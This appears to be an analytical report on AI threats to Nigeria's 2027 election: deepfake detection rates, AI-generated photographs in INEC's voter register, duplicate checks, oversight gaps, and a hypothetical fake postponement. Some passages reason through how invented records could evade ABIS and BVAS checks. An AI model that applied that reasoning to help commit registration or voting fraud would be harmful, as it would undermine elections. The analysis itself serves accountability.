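People cannot reliably detect fake speech by listening alone. In an experiment reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people spotted fake speech only 73 per cent of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Voice generators have improved since then.

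The biggest drawback of a careful check is that it is slow. Chioma Iruke of CDD said that comparing a disputed recording with a person's usual speech can take a week and sometimes months. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a Dubawa fact-checker, gave up on some audio claims during the 2023 election because she could not be sure of them. TheCable exposed the Atiku recording within a day, but that recording had audible joins. A clean clone of a private phone call, with no witnesses and no known source, could remain unresolved well after the vote.

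### Why most alerts can be wrong

As a made-up example, suppose INEC scans 100,000 posts, of which 1 per cent are deepfakes. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other posts, so it flags 900 deepfakes and 4,950 genuine posts. Only about 15 per cent of its alerts are right, even though the detector is fairly good, because genuine posts far outnumber deepfakes.

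The next table repeats the calculation for smaller groups of posts that people already suspect. The last row uses the full 100,000 posts again, but with a much better detector.

| Posts tested | Deepfakes among them | Detector | Fakes flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
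| 1,000 | 50% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |

A share of 50 per cent is plausible for suspicious material. Of the videos that Chandra and colleagues collected, 47 per cent were fake. Software is thus much more useful for checking clips that already seem doubtful than for scanning the whole internet. The 95 per cent figure is still somewhat optimistic, because genuine clips that arouse suspicion are likely to be odd or poor in quality, and a detector may wrongly flag more than 5 per cent of them.

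The last row matters because Nigeria's police say their tools detect deepfakes with 99 per cent accuracy, according to *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* (Ncube, 2026). That is ten percentage points above the best commercial result on the 2024 audio. Even if the tools were that accurate on every kind of post, half the alerts from a broad scan like this one would be false.

A false alarm does little harm if an analyst looks at the post and dismisses the alarm, but it does far more if INEC announces the result. If INEC relied on software and called a genuine video of rigging a deepfake, its authority would add to the liar's dividend. If other footage then proved the video genuine, people would have a reason to disbelieve INEC's next warning, which might be about a real deepfake.

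INEC also has an interest in many of these cases, because the fakes it fears most imitate its own staff and documents. Critics could therefore see a mistaken verdict as a cover-up. INEC would be safer publishing evidence that others can check, such as the impersonated official's location or the genuine result sheet, than quoting a detector's score.

### The UK Electoral Commission's pilot

The UK's Electoral Commission, which regulates elections and campaign spending, tried AI monitoring during local elections in May 2026. Its software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff reviewed these and judged ten seriously misleading, and the commission referred those ten to social media companies or the police. Vijay Rangarajan, its chief executive, said those posts had not had a "giant effect" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

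So about 7 per cent of the flagged posts led to action. This does not measure the detector's accuracy, because some of the other 137 posts may have been AI-made but harmless. The number of deepfakes the software missed is also unknown, and finding out would require people to check a sample of the posts it did not flag.

If the software had wrongly flagged 5 per cent of three million posts, staff would have had about 150,000 false alarms to check. The British system flagged far fewer posts, so it must have been much more selective, perhaps because it looked only for particular candidates or claims. A narrow search is manageable for a small team, but it may miss fakes that fall outside it.

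The commission aims to alert candidates and parties within three hours of a deepfake's appearance, because Rangarajan thinks one takes about that long to go viral. He is most concerned with fakes about the election itself, and gave the example of a video from Ireland's 2025 presidential race in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, seemed to announce that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. The video resembles the forged postponement letter that Amupitan expects in Nigeria.

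INEC's planned platform could copy the British arrangement, in which software narrows the search and people decide. But INEC would have to cover several languages across a much larger electorate, and it has six weeks left. Rangarajan himself doubts that an election commission should monitor social media on a large scale and would prefer others to do it. In Nigeria, NITDA already does some of this work.

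### What happens in private WhatsApp groups?

None of this monitoring reaches private WhatsApp groups, because encryption hides their messages from INEC and even from Meta.

This leaves out a large part of Nigerian political conversation. Millions of Africans get their news on mobile phones, often in closed WhatsApp groups, according to an analysis of fact-checking in four countries republished by allAfrica (2026). *Nigeria's First 'Deepfake Election'* (2026), which presents a report by the communications consultancy Bloomwit Africa, says 96.5 per cent of Nigerian internet users are on WhatsApp. The true share may be lower, but the app is clearly very popular.

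A monitoring team sees a fake on WhatsApp only when somebody posts it publicly or sends it to the team. A recording of a cloned voice could spread through hundreds of groups overnight and reach X the next morning, when the team would record it as new. Even a response within three hours would come too late for many voters. The team's copy would also no longer show who first sent the recording, when, or with what caption, and a fact-checker needs those details to trace it.

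## How did AI-generated photographs get into the voter register?

INEC says its own registration officers put the photographs in the register, using their voter-registration logins. It has identified 54 suspects in ten states and passed their details to law enforcement, but by early December there were no reports of a prosecution. INEC has removed more than 1.6 million invalid records from the 2025–26 registration drive, without saying how many had AI-generated photographs.

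### From the ward displays to the screenshots

From 9 to 15 October 2026, INEC displayed the preliminary register in registration areas, or wards. On 26 October it put the same register on its website, where anyone could look through entries from other parts of the country.

Screenshots soon spread on social media. Agbo (2026), in *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register*, describes photographs that looked AI-generated in records from parts of Edo State. Other people complained of duplicate entries or could not find their own names. Ukanwa (2026), in *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register*, reports that some of the alleged duplicates shared a National Identification Number, which should belong to only one person.

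INEC replied on 27 October that it was investigating the suspicious photographs, as Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC speaks on suspicious photos in voter register*. It said that it had flagged some questionable records during the ward displays and started a review, but that the online list was a draft and did not show all the corrections under way.

Bayode, the ICT director, went further on Arise Television on 30 October, saying that some of the pictures were AI-generated and others came from "very bad registration". He blamed registration officers in various states. He said INEC knew what they had done and how, but "honestly, I don't know why." His admission is better evidence than the screenshots, because people cannot reliably recognise AI-made faces by eye and INEC had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault.

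On 9 November Amupitan announced that INEC had identified 54 people in ten states. Two days later Mohammed Kudu Haruna, the national commissioner in charge of voter education, told a webinar that INEC had taken AI-generated photographs off the register and that the staff involved would face discipline, allAfrica reports.

### What an officer can do with a login

A new voter can start the registration form online but must then see a registration officer, who records their fingerprints and face. INEC gathers the records centrally, checks them with ABIS and prints voter cards for those that pass.

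The officer needs a login to enter records, so a dishonest one can add an invented name and a false picture without breaking into the system. The record will look like any other when it arrives. INEC does not appear to have explained how an officer could use a ready-made image instead of photographing the person in front of them.

Amupitan partly explained this at a press conference on 9 November, where he said, according to allAfrica, that some officers had misused rules meant for exceptional cases, including people with disabilities. Any registration system that relies on fingerprints needs an exception for people who cannot give them. If officers used that exception to register people who did not exist, the photograph may have been the only biometric data in the record, and AI can generate as many faces as needed.

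An AI-looking photograph can belong to a real voter if someone swapped the picture on the voter's record or the voter used a flattering filter. INEC's technical assessment also looked for substituted photographs, and Haruna said INEC would struggle to stop people from digitally altering their own photographs before uploading them. INEC needs to correct these voters' records rather than delete them.

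INEC probably identified the 54 suspects from login records. But a login shows only which account created a record, and a colleague who knew the password could have used that account. INEC would need other evidence, such as who had the registration device that day, before punishing anyone.

### How ABIS looks for duplicates

ABIS converts each new registrant's fingerprints and face into numerical templates and compares them with those of other registrants. If two templates are similar enough, it flags the record for examination. BVAS does a simpler check, comparing one person with one record.

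The search is so large that mistakes are inevitable. Checking about 11.1 million new records against the 93.5 million on the 2023 register takes roughly a million billion comparisons. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion, it would produce about 1,000 false matches, so people have to review the records it flags.

Many genuine matches are innocent too. Amupitan said most complaints about missing names came from people who had registered between 2011 and 2023, moved house and then registered again instead of transferring, according to ThisDay's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026). ABIS cancelled their second registration but left them on the register at their old address, so they may have to travel far to vote.

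INEC also used ABIS in the 2021–22 registration exercise, when it found more than 2.78 million of about 12.3 million registrations invalid, or about 23 per cent. The share for 2025–26 is 14.5 per cent. Fewer people may have registered twice this time, or INEC may have missed more of the invalid records. The totals alone are not enough to tell which.

ABIS did not remove all the invalid records from the old register. Innocent reports that the roughly 2.4 million invalid names found there included entries such as "AAAA" and "BBBB", and cases where one name and picture appeared in five registrations. ABIS should have found these duplicates, so INEC may have used it mainly to check new records, without comparing all the old ones with each other.

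### Which false records could ABIS miss?

ABIS is designed to find people who appear more than once, so an invented person who appears only once is much harder for it to catch. The table shows what should happen to different kinds of false record if the software works well.

| False record | Would ABIS find a match? |
|---|---|
| A real person registered twice | Yes, from the fingerprints and face |
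| One AI-generated face used for several names | Yes, from the face |
| Several AI-generated faces, all with the officer's own fingerprints | Yes, from the fingerprints |
| A new AI-generated face with no fingerprints | No |
| A new AI-generated face with the fingerprints of someone not yet registered | No |

Bayode said INEC discovered the questionable entries when it ran ABIS. The system may have caught them because officers reused faces or fingerprints. It may also have flagged records with missing or poor-quality data, which would catch some invented people without any duplicate. But if an officer generated a new face each time and found a way around the fingerprint check, ABIS would have nothing to match.

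INEC would need other methods to find those records, such as looking for an officer who registered an unusual number of people without fingerprints or entered dozens of records within a few minutes. The technical assessment covered unusual registration patterns and irregular transactions. INEC could also compare each photograph with the one held under the same National Identification Number, but this would work only if the number was genuine and the government's picture was good enough.

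Software that recognises AI-generated faces might help as well, though among millions of mostly genuine photographs it would raise many false alarms.

### How many records did INEC remove?

Amupitan gave the fullest figures on 9 November:

| Records from the 2025–26 registration drive | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected | 11,088,238 |
| Flagged by ABIS | 1,545,052 |
| Confirmed invalid and left out of the preliminary register | 1,277,052 |
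| Reviewed after the display | 268,000 |
| Confirmed invalid in that review | 217,722 |
| Cleared in that review | 50,278 |
| Found invalid in additional screening | 113,886 |
| Total confirmed invalid and removed | 1,608,660 |

INEC separately removed 873 records of people who had died. ThisDay gives a combined total of 1,609,553, which is 20 more than the sum of the two figures and is probably a mistake.

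The number of new voters is less certain. *Nigeria's Registered Voters Rise to 103 Million* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that Amupitan said on 5 October that the drive had attracted 10,772,421 new registrants. According to Innocent, he said on 25 November that INEC had kept more than 10.77 million. But subtracting the 1,608,660 invalid records from the records collected leaves only about 9.48 million. INEC should explain the gap of nearly 1.3 million when it publishes the final register.

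INEC's figures for complaints also changed. On 25 November Amupitan spoke of about 311,000 complaints, about 232,000 of them genuine. Two weeks earlier he had described 268,000 cases and 217,722 invalid records. Both sets of figures could be right, because several people can complain about one record and some complaints concern missing names, but INEC has not reconciled them.

The 268 records reported on 2 November in *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026) may be the 268,000 cases that Amupitan announced a week later, with the thousands left off. Innocent's report of 26 November likewise mentions 113 further irregular records, where INEC's earlier figure was 113,886. The figure of 268 is therefore an unreliable count of AI-generated photographs, but it would be equally wrong to assume that all 268,000 cases involved AI.

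The age of the records is another reason for caution. Amupitan said most of the strange pictures, duplicates and unusual names circulating online came from the 2011–2023 register. Convincing AI-generated faces were not widely available until about 2019. If a picture dates from 2011, it is probably a bad photograph rather than an AI-generated one, unless somebody replaced it later.

### Does INEC's defence hold up?

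INEC has defended itself on two grounds, that its own system found the false entries and that the published list was only a draft.

The figures largely support the claim about INEC's system. ABIS flagged 1,545,052 records, and INEC had settled 1,277,052 of them before the display. That left 268,000, exactly the number of cases INEC reviewed afterwards. These were probably the same records. If so, ABIS had flagged about 93 per cent of the records that INEC eventually confirmed as invalid.

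But the same calculation implies that INEC published 217,722 invalid records after its own software had flagged them. If the additional screening covered records that ABIS had not flagged, INEC also published another 113,886 invalid records that ABIS had missed.

This reading is uncertain because allAfrica reports that INEC reviewed the 268,000 cases after public complaints, which would give voters more of the credit. But the number of cases exactly matches the number of unsettled ABIS records, so complaints are unlikely to be the full explanation, though they may have pushed INEC to review the cases sooner. The number is also suspiciously round, so at least one of the published figures may be an estimate.

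The argument that the list was a draft has some merit, because INEC displays a preliminary register so that the public can find mistakes. Leaving out every flagged record would also have been unfair to the 50,278 voters whose records INEC later cleared. They might have looked for their names in October and wrongly concluded that they could not vote.

Still, INEC could have marked the doubtful entries as under review. It had even more reason to do so online, because by 26 October the ward displays had been over for eleven days and INEC knew some records were questionable. Instead it published them unlabelled alongside those of genuine voters and explained the next day, after the screenshots had spread.

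The online release let many more people examine the register than a week of ward displays could, and their complaints made INEC look again at records dating back as far as 2011. INEC had announced a nationwide exercise in February 2026 to update voters' biometrics and resolve inconsistencies, but postponed it until after the election because people objected that the vote was too close. It is therefore cleaning up only the most obvious faults in the old records for now.

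### The 54 suspects

The suspects are 19 permanent INEC employees and 35 temporary staff, according to allAfrica's account of Amupitan's meeting with party leaders on 1 December. He said they faced disciplinary proceedings and possible prosecution. INEC has not published their names or said what each did.

It is therefore hard to tell whether INEC has found everyone responsible. Bayode spoke of officers "across the states nationwide", but the 54 suspects come from ten states. If they had created all 331,608 records that INEC removed after the display, each would have made about 6,100, or about 18 a day over an eleven-month registration drive. That is possible, but INEC has not claimed it, and many of the records may be ordinary duplicates.

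The motive is also unknown. An officer might invent voters to look productive, or a politician might pay for names in a particular area. These possibilities call for different responses, because the officer may have no further plans, whereas the politician would need help on election day to turn the names into votes.

INEC has promised stronger biometric capture and verification to prevent a repeat. Those changes may help, but the officers already had permission to use the system, so INEC also needs to limit what one person can do alone. It could require a second official to approve any registration that lacks fingerprints. In November, Nigeria's Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative complained that INEC had not told the public how it protects voter records from unauthorised access, allAfrica reports.

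### SERAP's demand for an outside investigation

The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian rights group, wants someone other than INEC to investigate the suspected AI-generated photographs and alleged alterations to personal data. It wrote to President Tinubu asking him to assign the investigation to Vincent Olatunji, head of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), according to *Probe alleged AI-generated photos, manipulation of INEC voter register, SERAP tells Tinubu* (Ajasa, 2026). The NDPC enforces Nigeria's data protection law.

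Three weeks later SERAP sued both commissions over the alleged use of AI-generated photographs by INEC officials and the failure to protect voters' personal data (Nwafor, 2026, *SERAP sues NDPC, INEC over alleged AI manipulation of voters’ register*). The NDPC does not appear to have replied publicly to SERAP's demand.

Data protection law is slightly awkward to apply here because an invented voter has no privacy to protect. The case seems stronger for real people whose photographs or details someone changed. The NDPC could still usefully ask who had access to the register and whether INEC monitored them.

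An outside investigation would also be more credible than INEC's account of its own staff. SERAP's request to Tinubu was problematic because he is a candidate in the election that uses this register. A court order would avoid the appearance that he controlled the inquiry, though the court may not rule before 16 January.

### Could a false entry become a vote?

A false name can produce a vote only if the record stays on the register after the clean-up, someone obtains the voter card, and a person passes the BVAS check at the right polling unit. Amupitan relied on this last step when he assured Nigerians that BVAS would prevent multiple voting.

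An AI-generated face with no fingerprints would be difficult to vote with, because the BVAS would have to accept a living person's face as that of somebody who never existed. A dishonest polling official might try holding a picture up to the camera, but this would work only if the device could not tell a picture from a live face. The official would also have to do it in front of voters and party agents, or with their cooperation.

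A false record is more dangerous if it has real fingerprints, because BVAS accepts either a fingerprint or a face. An accomplice who gave their fingerprints at registration could pass despite the false photograph. If the accomplice was also registered under their own name, ABIS should have matched the fingerprints. The method would work best for someone with no other registration, such as a child or a foreigner, and would give that person one vote.

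Ordinary duplicate registrations may be a bigger risk than AI-generated faces. Someone registered twice with their own biometrics could pass the check at two polling units, because their biometrics would match both records. BVAS would not stop this unless the devices shared information about who had already voted. The ink that officials put on voters' fingers and the journey between polling units should make a second attempt harder.

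Real voters could also be harmed if an officer replaced their photographs with AI-generated ones, because the face check would probably fail. They could still use a fingerprint, but people with worn fingertips depend on the face check and might be turned away.

Some cards for false records may already exist, because INEC was handing out cards from the first two phases of the registration drive when it announced the end of that clean-up on 9 November. A card for a deleted record should be useless as long as INEC loads the final register onto every BVAS before the vote.

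False names make turnout figures less reliable even if nobody votes with them. Without the roughly 2.4 million invalid names in the old register, turnout in 2023 would have been about 27.4 per cent instead of 26.7. The national difference is small, but in a polling unit where many of the names were false, a turnout that looked normal could mean that almost every real voter had taken part, or that someone had used the false names.

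## Who checks INEC's use of AI, and why do critics doubt it is ready?

INEC mostly checks its own use of AI. Its technology committee reviews AI projects and the full Commission approves them. An ethics committee with outside members was still a proposal in about March 2026, and INEC does not appear to have set it up since. INEC was still finishing its AI policy on 11 November and does not appear to have published it. The critics are right that outsiders have had little chance to examine INEC's systems, but some overlook rules and response teams that already exist.

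### The approval route

The AI unit's proposals go to the Information Technology and Voter Registry Committee and then to the full Commission. According to Arizona State University's profile, this rule covers proposals that start in the ICT Department, including the AI unit's. It is less clear what happens if another department wants to subscribe to an AI service by itself.

INEC's *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment* (2025) partly closes this gap because it applies to every department and supplier. It also makes the technology committee responsible for monitoring whether they comply. The committee therefore has to look for faults in tools it has already reviewed, which is awkward for any reviewer.

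The policy's clause on AI requires that people be able to verify what an AI system does, so that its errors do not affect the outcome of an election. INEC must periodically review its AI models for bias against any group of voters and rigorously test any AI used for accreditation or collation. Another clause requires INEC to publish audit findings regularly. INEC therefore has public rules for AI, but they take up little more than a page.

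The published copy of the policy gives 25 September 2025 as its effective date but leaves the date of signature blank. It also relies on the Electoral Act 2022, which the 2026 Act has replaced. Neither fault necessarily makes the policy invalid, but INEC should issue a signed and updated version.

This route controls only the tools that INEC adopts. The officers who put AI-generated photographs in the voter register presumably did so without a committee's approval. INEC needs separate rules for staff use of their own AI programs, and its unpublished AI policy would be an obvious place for them.

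### Does the ethics committee exist?

INEC's AI Roadmap describes an AI Oversight and Ethics Committee, separate from the technology committee. Its members would come from the ICT, legal, electoral operations and voter education departments, along with an AI consultant and civil society representatives. The committee would review every AI system and receive early complaints.

The committee probably does not exist yet. International IDEA's researchers called it "proposed", INEC has not announced its creation, and reports of Amupitan's speeches on 14 October and 25 November do not mention it.

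Even if INEC set up the committee, it would not be fully independent, because four INEC departments would have seats. But its civil society members could ask why a tool was needed and tell the public if they got no answer. Voters could also take complaints about an AI system to the committee instead of the department that runs it.

### The AI policy, from March to December

INEC held a workshop in Lagos on 16 March 2026 to develop a "regulatory framework" for its use of AI, according to *2027 Polls and AI-mediated Threats* (Ololajulo, 2026). INEC has since called this document a governance framework and an AI policy.

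By September INEC was describing the policy as developed, but on 14 October Amupitan said INEC was still finalising it with help from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a non-profit that advises election commissions. allAfrica's *Ai Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026) lists integrity, transparency, human intervention and public auditing among the policy's principles.

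On 11 November Haruna, the national commissioner for voter education, told a webinar, "We have that policy. Very soon, we will concretise it". He promised to share it with the media once that was done, according to allAfrica's *INEC Identifies Staff Behind Fake Voters' Register Photos in 10 States* (2026). These statements are compatible if INEC had a draft in September and has been revising it since. The policy's publication has not been reported, and Suleiman's account of the 25 November speech does not mention the policy.

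Haruna explained the delay by saying that AI changes quickly and that even the most advanced countries lack concrete policies on it. Rapid change is a weak reason to withhold the policy when INEC could instead revise it often. Its technology policy already provides for regular reviews, and INEC could treat the AI policy the same way by publishing a dated version now and correcting it after the election.

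Meanwhile, INEC is using AI on the voter register and preparing to use it on result sheets. If INEC published the policy in mid-December, it would come too late to influence the choice of tools, but observers could still use it in January to judge whether officials were following the rules.

### What the October forum asked for

The AI and Democracy Forum met in Abuja from 14 to 16 October. Yiaga Africa organised it with INEC and other partners, so the forum's demands did not come from opponents of the commission. allAfrica's *INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026) reports the promises and recommendations in its outcome document. This is how those on oversight stood in early December:

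| Promise or demand | Status |
|---|---|
| INEC will finish its AI policy | Unfinished on 11 November, with no announcement since |
| INEC will adopt a binding principle of human oversight | The 2025 technology policy requires human checks, but INEC has not announced the new principle |
| INEC should publish the AI policy | Not met |
| INEC should publish a protocol for handling result sheets | Partly met, through a spoken explanation on 17 November |
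| Independent auditors should check election technology before the vote | No published audit |
| Suppliers should be accountable and procurement transparent | Contract rules exist, but INEC has not named its suppliers for the AI pilots |

The forum also wanted a person to review every AI alert about a duplicate voter or an odd result, with no automatic deletion or rejection. On paper, INEC already does this for the register. An authorised officer decides whether to remove each record that ABIS flags. The system records the officer's name and the time of each decision, and voters can appeal, according to the Arizona State University profile.

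A binding principle would still need enough staff to apply it. ABIS flagged 1,545,052 records from the latest registration drive. At one minute per record, 20 people working eight hours a day would need about 160 working days to check them all. INEC has not said how many reviewers it had or how long they spent on each record. If they were rushed, they may have approved the software's results without properly checking them.

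### The protocol for result sheets

Civic groups had asked for a protocol well before the forum. Before the Osun election in August, EU-SDGN, a group of organisations in a European Union programme to support Nigerian democracy, and others issued a statement on INEC's new regulations. Yiaga Africa and CJID signed it.

The groups objected to a "backend validation" step after an officer sends a result and before it appears on IReV. Party agents and observers cannot see this step. The groups said the public had little information about what INEC checks, who does the checking or how long it should take. They also feared that one polling unit could have conflicting results on the paper sheet, the scanned image and the electronic form. They wanted INEC to drop the electronic form, and either end the hidden validation or open it to independent scrutiny.

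INEC kept the form, but Bayode gave a fuller explanation at a Yiaga Africa meeting on 17 November, according to allAfrica's *INEC Proposes Code to Regulate Independent Result Tabulation* (2026). The system compares the typed figures with the paper sheet. It also rejects blurred pictures and checks that the sheet belongs to that polling unit and that the arithmetic is correct.

Bayode also said that when the software misreads untidy handwriting, the officer can examine the flagged figure and then proceed. A dishonest officer could use the same option to submit a false figure. INEC could reduce that risk by recording every override and showing it beside the scanned sheet on IReV.

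Nine days later Eta-Messi described the system as stricter, saying it "will block you if your entries are not correct", allAfrica reports. Both officials may be right if the officer can override a handwriting alert but not an alert that a total exceeds the number of accredited voters. Polling staff and party agents need to know which alerts an officer can override, and a written protocol could list them.

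The explanation had not settled the matter by the National Assembly hearing on 30 November. Oluwafeni John, head of research at Kimpact Development Initiative, a Nigerian civic group, asked for a way to reconcile the paper and electronic forms. Senator Abdulaziz Yar'Adua, vice-chairman of the committee, questioned whether parties and voters knew the new procedure well enough. INEC's answer is that the paper sheet comes first. A collation officer therefore knows which figure to prefer, but not how to investigate why the two differ.

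INEC probably has the legal power to introduce the form, since the Electoral Act lets it choose its forms and issue guidelines, as allAfrica notes. In ARISE News' *Samson Itodo*, Yiaga Africa's executive director calls for a clear protocol for tracking a result from the polling unit to the declaration.

### Audits and outside checks

INEC says it wants outside experts to examine its AI. It has been working with the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Society of Engineers on independent reviews, according to the Arizona State University profile. These bodies could review the AI well if INEC gave them enough access, but neither appears to have published a review.

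INEC has also promised a wider audit of its election technology, but it is unclear how far this has got, and no findings are public. A newspaper editorial on 30 September credited INEC with already carrying out the audit, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. But in the speech that Peoples Gazette reported, Amupitan said only that planning was going ahead while INEC waited for the full release of its funds.

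The rehearsal on 28 November tested the equipment, but INEC ran it, using dummy ballots and invented parties. An independent auditor would look for problems a rehearsal can miss, such as whether someone with a staff password could alter a result after it is uploaded.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. Bayode has promised that INEC will preserve the metadata of result sheets on IReV, according to allAfrica's *INEC Pledges Not to Tamper With Metadata of Election Results On Irev* (2026). Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the time it was created. One participant at the meeting cited a review that had allegedly found results uploaded before voting began. A wrongly set clock could produce the same record, so a strange time would be a reason to investigate but not proof of fraud. The promise will help most if INEC lets observers see the data while there is still time to challenge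 a result. Observers will have less to check at collation because INEC will not put collation sheets on IReV.

### Is anyone accountable for the technology?

Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, an election consultant at CDD, told Deutsche Welle that the danger of AI is "the absence of effective accountability for its deployment", not the technology itself. Voters need to know that people and institutions control the technology and that independent experts have examined it. He also warned that AI intrusion into INEC's portal could damage its credibility when public confidence is already low.

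INEC has some means of accountability. It has an approval process and requires human checks. It also identified 54 suspects over the register photographs, which suggests that it can trace at least some misconduct to individual staff.

But INEC investigated its own employees and has not published the evidence. Mgbeahuruike's demand for independent scrutiny remains largely unmet. This is the critics' strongest complaint, because even if the AI tools work perfectly well, voters have only INEC's assurance that they do.

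### Could AI become an excuse?

Daily Trust, a national newspaper, agreed with INEC about the threat in its editorial of 30 September, which appears on allAfrica as *INEC Must Brace Up for Ai Threat* (2026). But the newspaper worried that INEC might later blame AI for its own poor communication or operational failures. It asked INEC to assess the likely forms of attack, test its systems and prepare national and state teams that could answer a damaging falsehood within the same news cycle.

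The last presidential election supports this concern, since INEC did not attribute the IReV failure to deepfakes. If uploads fail again in January, fakes may well spread while results are missing, but INEC would still be responsible for the failure.

INEC has met some of the newspaper's requests. It was only considering a mock presidential election when the editorial appeared, but held one nationwide two months later. It has also trained its public affairs officers to verify suspicious material and pass it to the right people. The newspaper welcomed this training but said workshops were not enough. INEC has not published an assessment of the likely attacks or a target time for responding to them.

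allAfrica's *Jega Warns Against Unchecked Use of Ai* (2026) reports a similar call from Attahiru Jega, a former INEC chairman, for safeguards before the vote. Jega knows the commission from the inside, so INEC cannot easily dismiss him as someone who underestimates the difficulty of its work.

### Does Nigeria lack a dedicated unit and a rapid response?

Two commentators questioned Nigeria's readiness in March 2026. One of them, digital rights advocate Wale Bakare, writes in *How Malicious AI Networks Will Threaten Nigeria's 2027 Elections* that the country had no national AI governance framework, no "dedicated election cybersecurity unit" and no coordinated system for responding quickly to election disinformation. His main fear is an AI "swarm", a coordinated network of bots, fake accounts and deepfake generators that could publish false stories in several Nigerian languages at once.

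INEC's AI unit does not disprove Bakare's second point, because it is a general AI office and he was asking for a cybersecurity unit. INEC had approved the AI unit ten months earlier, Oloniruha reported. The National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre works with INEC, but its job is much broader than elections. Bakare wanted the centre and NITDA, the technology regulator, to expand before the vote.

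His claim about rapid response is now too strong. Besides its situation room, NITDA has direct channels for taking urgent cases to technology companies, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026). But regulators at the same meeting in May thought coordination needed work, and participants stressed the need for joint procedures, rapid-response teams and an agreed lead agency for each kind of crisis.

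Jide Ololajulo asked whether INEC could answer a viral falsehood in "real-time" on election day. He argued that a late denial would be useless in a country so sceptical of official explanations. Late denials may still help journalists and courts, but not voters who have already gone home without voting. He also advised INEC to hire data scientists and AI consultants if it had none. INEC has not disclosed how many specialists work in its AI unit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took that advice.

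SB Morgen Intelligence, a research firm, issued a broader warning after surveying 829 people about AI and the election. TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared* reports that most Nigerians fear AI will spread political misinformation, yet still rely on social media for political news. The survey is good evidence of public concern, but respondents could not know how well INEC's staff and systems would perform.

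### Does secrecy protect INEC's systems?

INEC argues that if it reveals too much about how its systems work, attackers could exploit their weaknesses. It calls its approach "guided transparency". According to the Arizona State University profile, INEC intends to explain what each system does and why, and to publish independent test results, while controlling the release of technical details. Outside reviewers must also follow Nigeria's data protection law, because some of the systems hold voters' fingerprints and faces.

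The argument is sound for some details. Forgers with a copy of INEC's deepfake detector could keep adjusting a cloned voice until it passed, and a map of INEC's servers would help a hacker choose a target.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the information that the forum and civic groups requested. A forger gains little from knowing who sits on the ethics committee, how often ABIS makes a mistake or who settles a dispute between two result forms. Auditors can also examine sensitive code in confidence and publish only their conclusions. Even when a system must resist expert attackers, security engineers generally try to design it to stay safe if outsiders know everything about it except the passwords and keys.

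Secrecy also does little against insiders such as the suspects in the register affair, who already had access to the registration system. An outside reviewer might have noticed that officers could too easily register people without fingerprints, and INEC could have tightened the rule before anyone abused it.

INEC could satisfy most of its critics without abandoning guided transparency. Under that approach, it has already promised to publish the results of independent tests, and under its own technology policy it is supposed to publish audit findings. Six weeks before the presidential vote, it does not appear to have published either for its AI tools.

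## How would a fake announcement or result be corrected during the election?

INEC could expose a fake postponement announcement within minutes, because it knows whether it has postponed the vote. Reaching everyone who heard the fake would be much harder. An altered result sheet could take longer to disprove, especially if the polling officer has not yet uploaded the genuine one. The two examples below are invented, and the times in them are guesses.

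### A cloned voice postpones the vote

Suppose that at 7 p.m. on Friday 15 January, a voice note starts to circulate in WhatsApp groups in a northern state. A voice resembling the state's Resident Electoral Commissioner says in Hausa that the ballot papers have not arrived and that voting there will take place a week later. The claim sounds plausible to anyone who remembers the last-minute postponement of 2019.

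INEC's monitoring software cannot access the message. Polling staff and party agents are probably the first to doubt it, because they are preparing for the morning and nobody has told them to stop. By 7.30 some of them are phoning INEC's local office. Other voters could try INEC's Citizens' Contact Centre, which INEC's *Communication Policy* (2019) covers, or the National Human Rights Commission's free line for reporting election incidents, 6472.

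The observer group Yiaga Africa places supervisors across local government areas before an election, partly to check social media claims, according to Alor and Eweje. A supervisor who sees ballot papers leaving the local INEC office has good evidence against the voice note.

By 8 p.m. news of the fake postponement has reached INEC's headquarters in Abuja. Officials there know that the Commission has not postponed anything, so they can deny it without a deepfake detector, even if the state commissioner's phone is switched off. They should still try to reach her, because voters who think they heard her announce it will want to hear from her.

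At 8.30 INEC publishes a denial on its website and social media accounts. It used a press statement this way when posts claimed that Amupitan had endorsed a partisan message on X, calling the claim a fabrication and saying he had no personal account there. Journalists can quote a written statement, but people who received a voice note in Hausa need a reply they can listen to. But if INEC sends out a recording of the real commissioner, voters will have two recordings of what sounds like the same woman, so a live interview on a radio station they know would be more convincing.

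INEC therefore spends the next hour calling radio stations. At a drill for regulators in May, a representative of the information ministry suggested that contacting editors directly often works better than formal sanctions alone. INEC can already reach many editors through the Nigerian Guild of Editors, with which it held a workshop on 5 October (Ajayi, 2026, *101 days to 2027 polls*). Stations can repeat the correct date in every bulletin, in the same language as the fake. Any station that has already broadcast the voice note needs to correct it on air.

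Private groups are the hardest to reach, because INEC's denial gets into them only if a member passes it on. INEC's temporary staff, party agents, teachers and clerics could do a lot of this. Some groups would have the correction by 9 p.m., but others would never get it. Meanwhile, NITDA, the technology regulator, could ask social media companies to remove public copies, but that might take all night.

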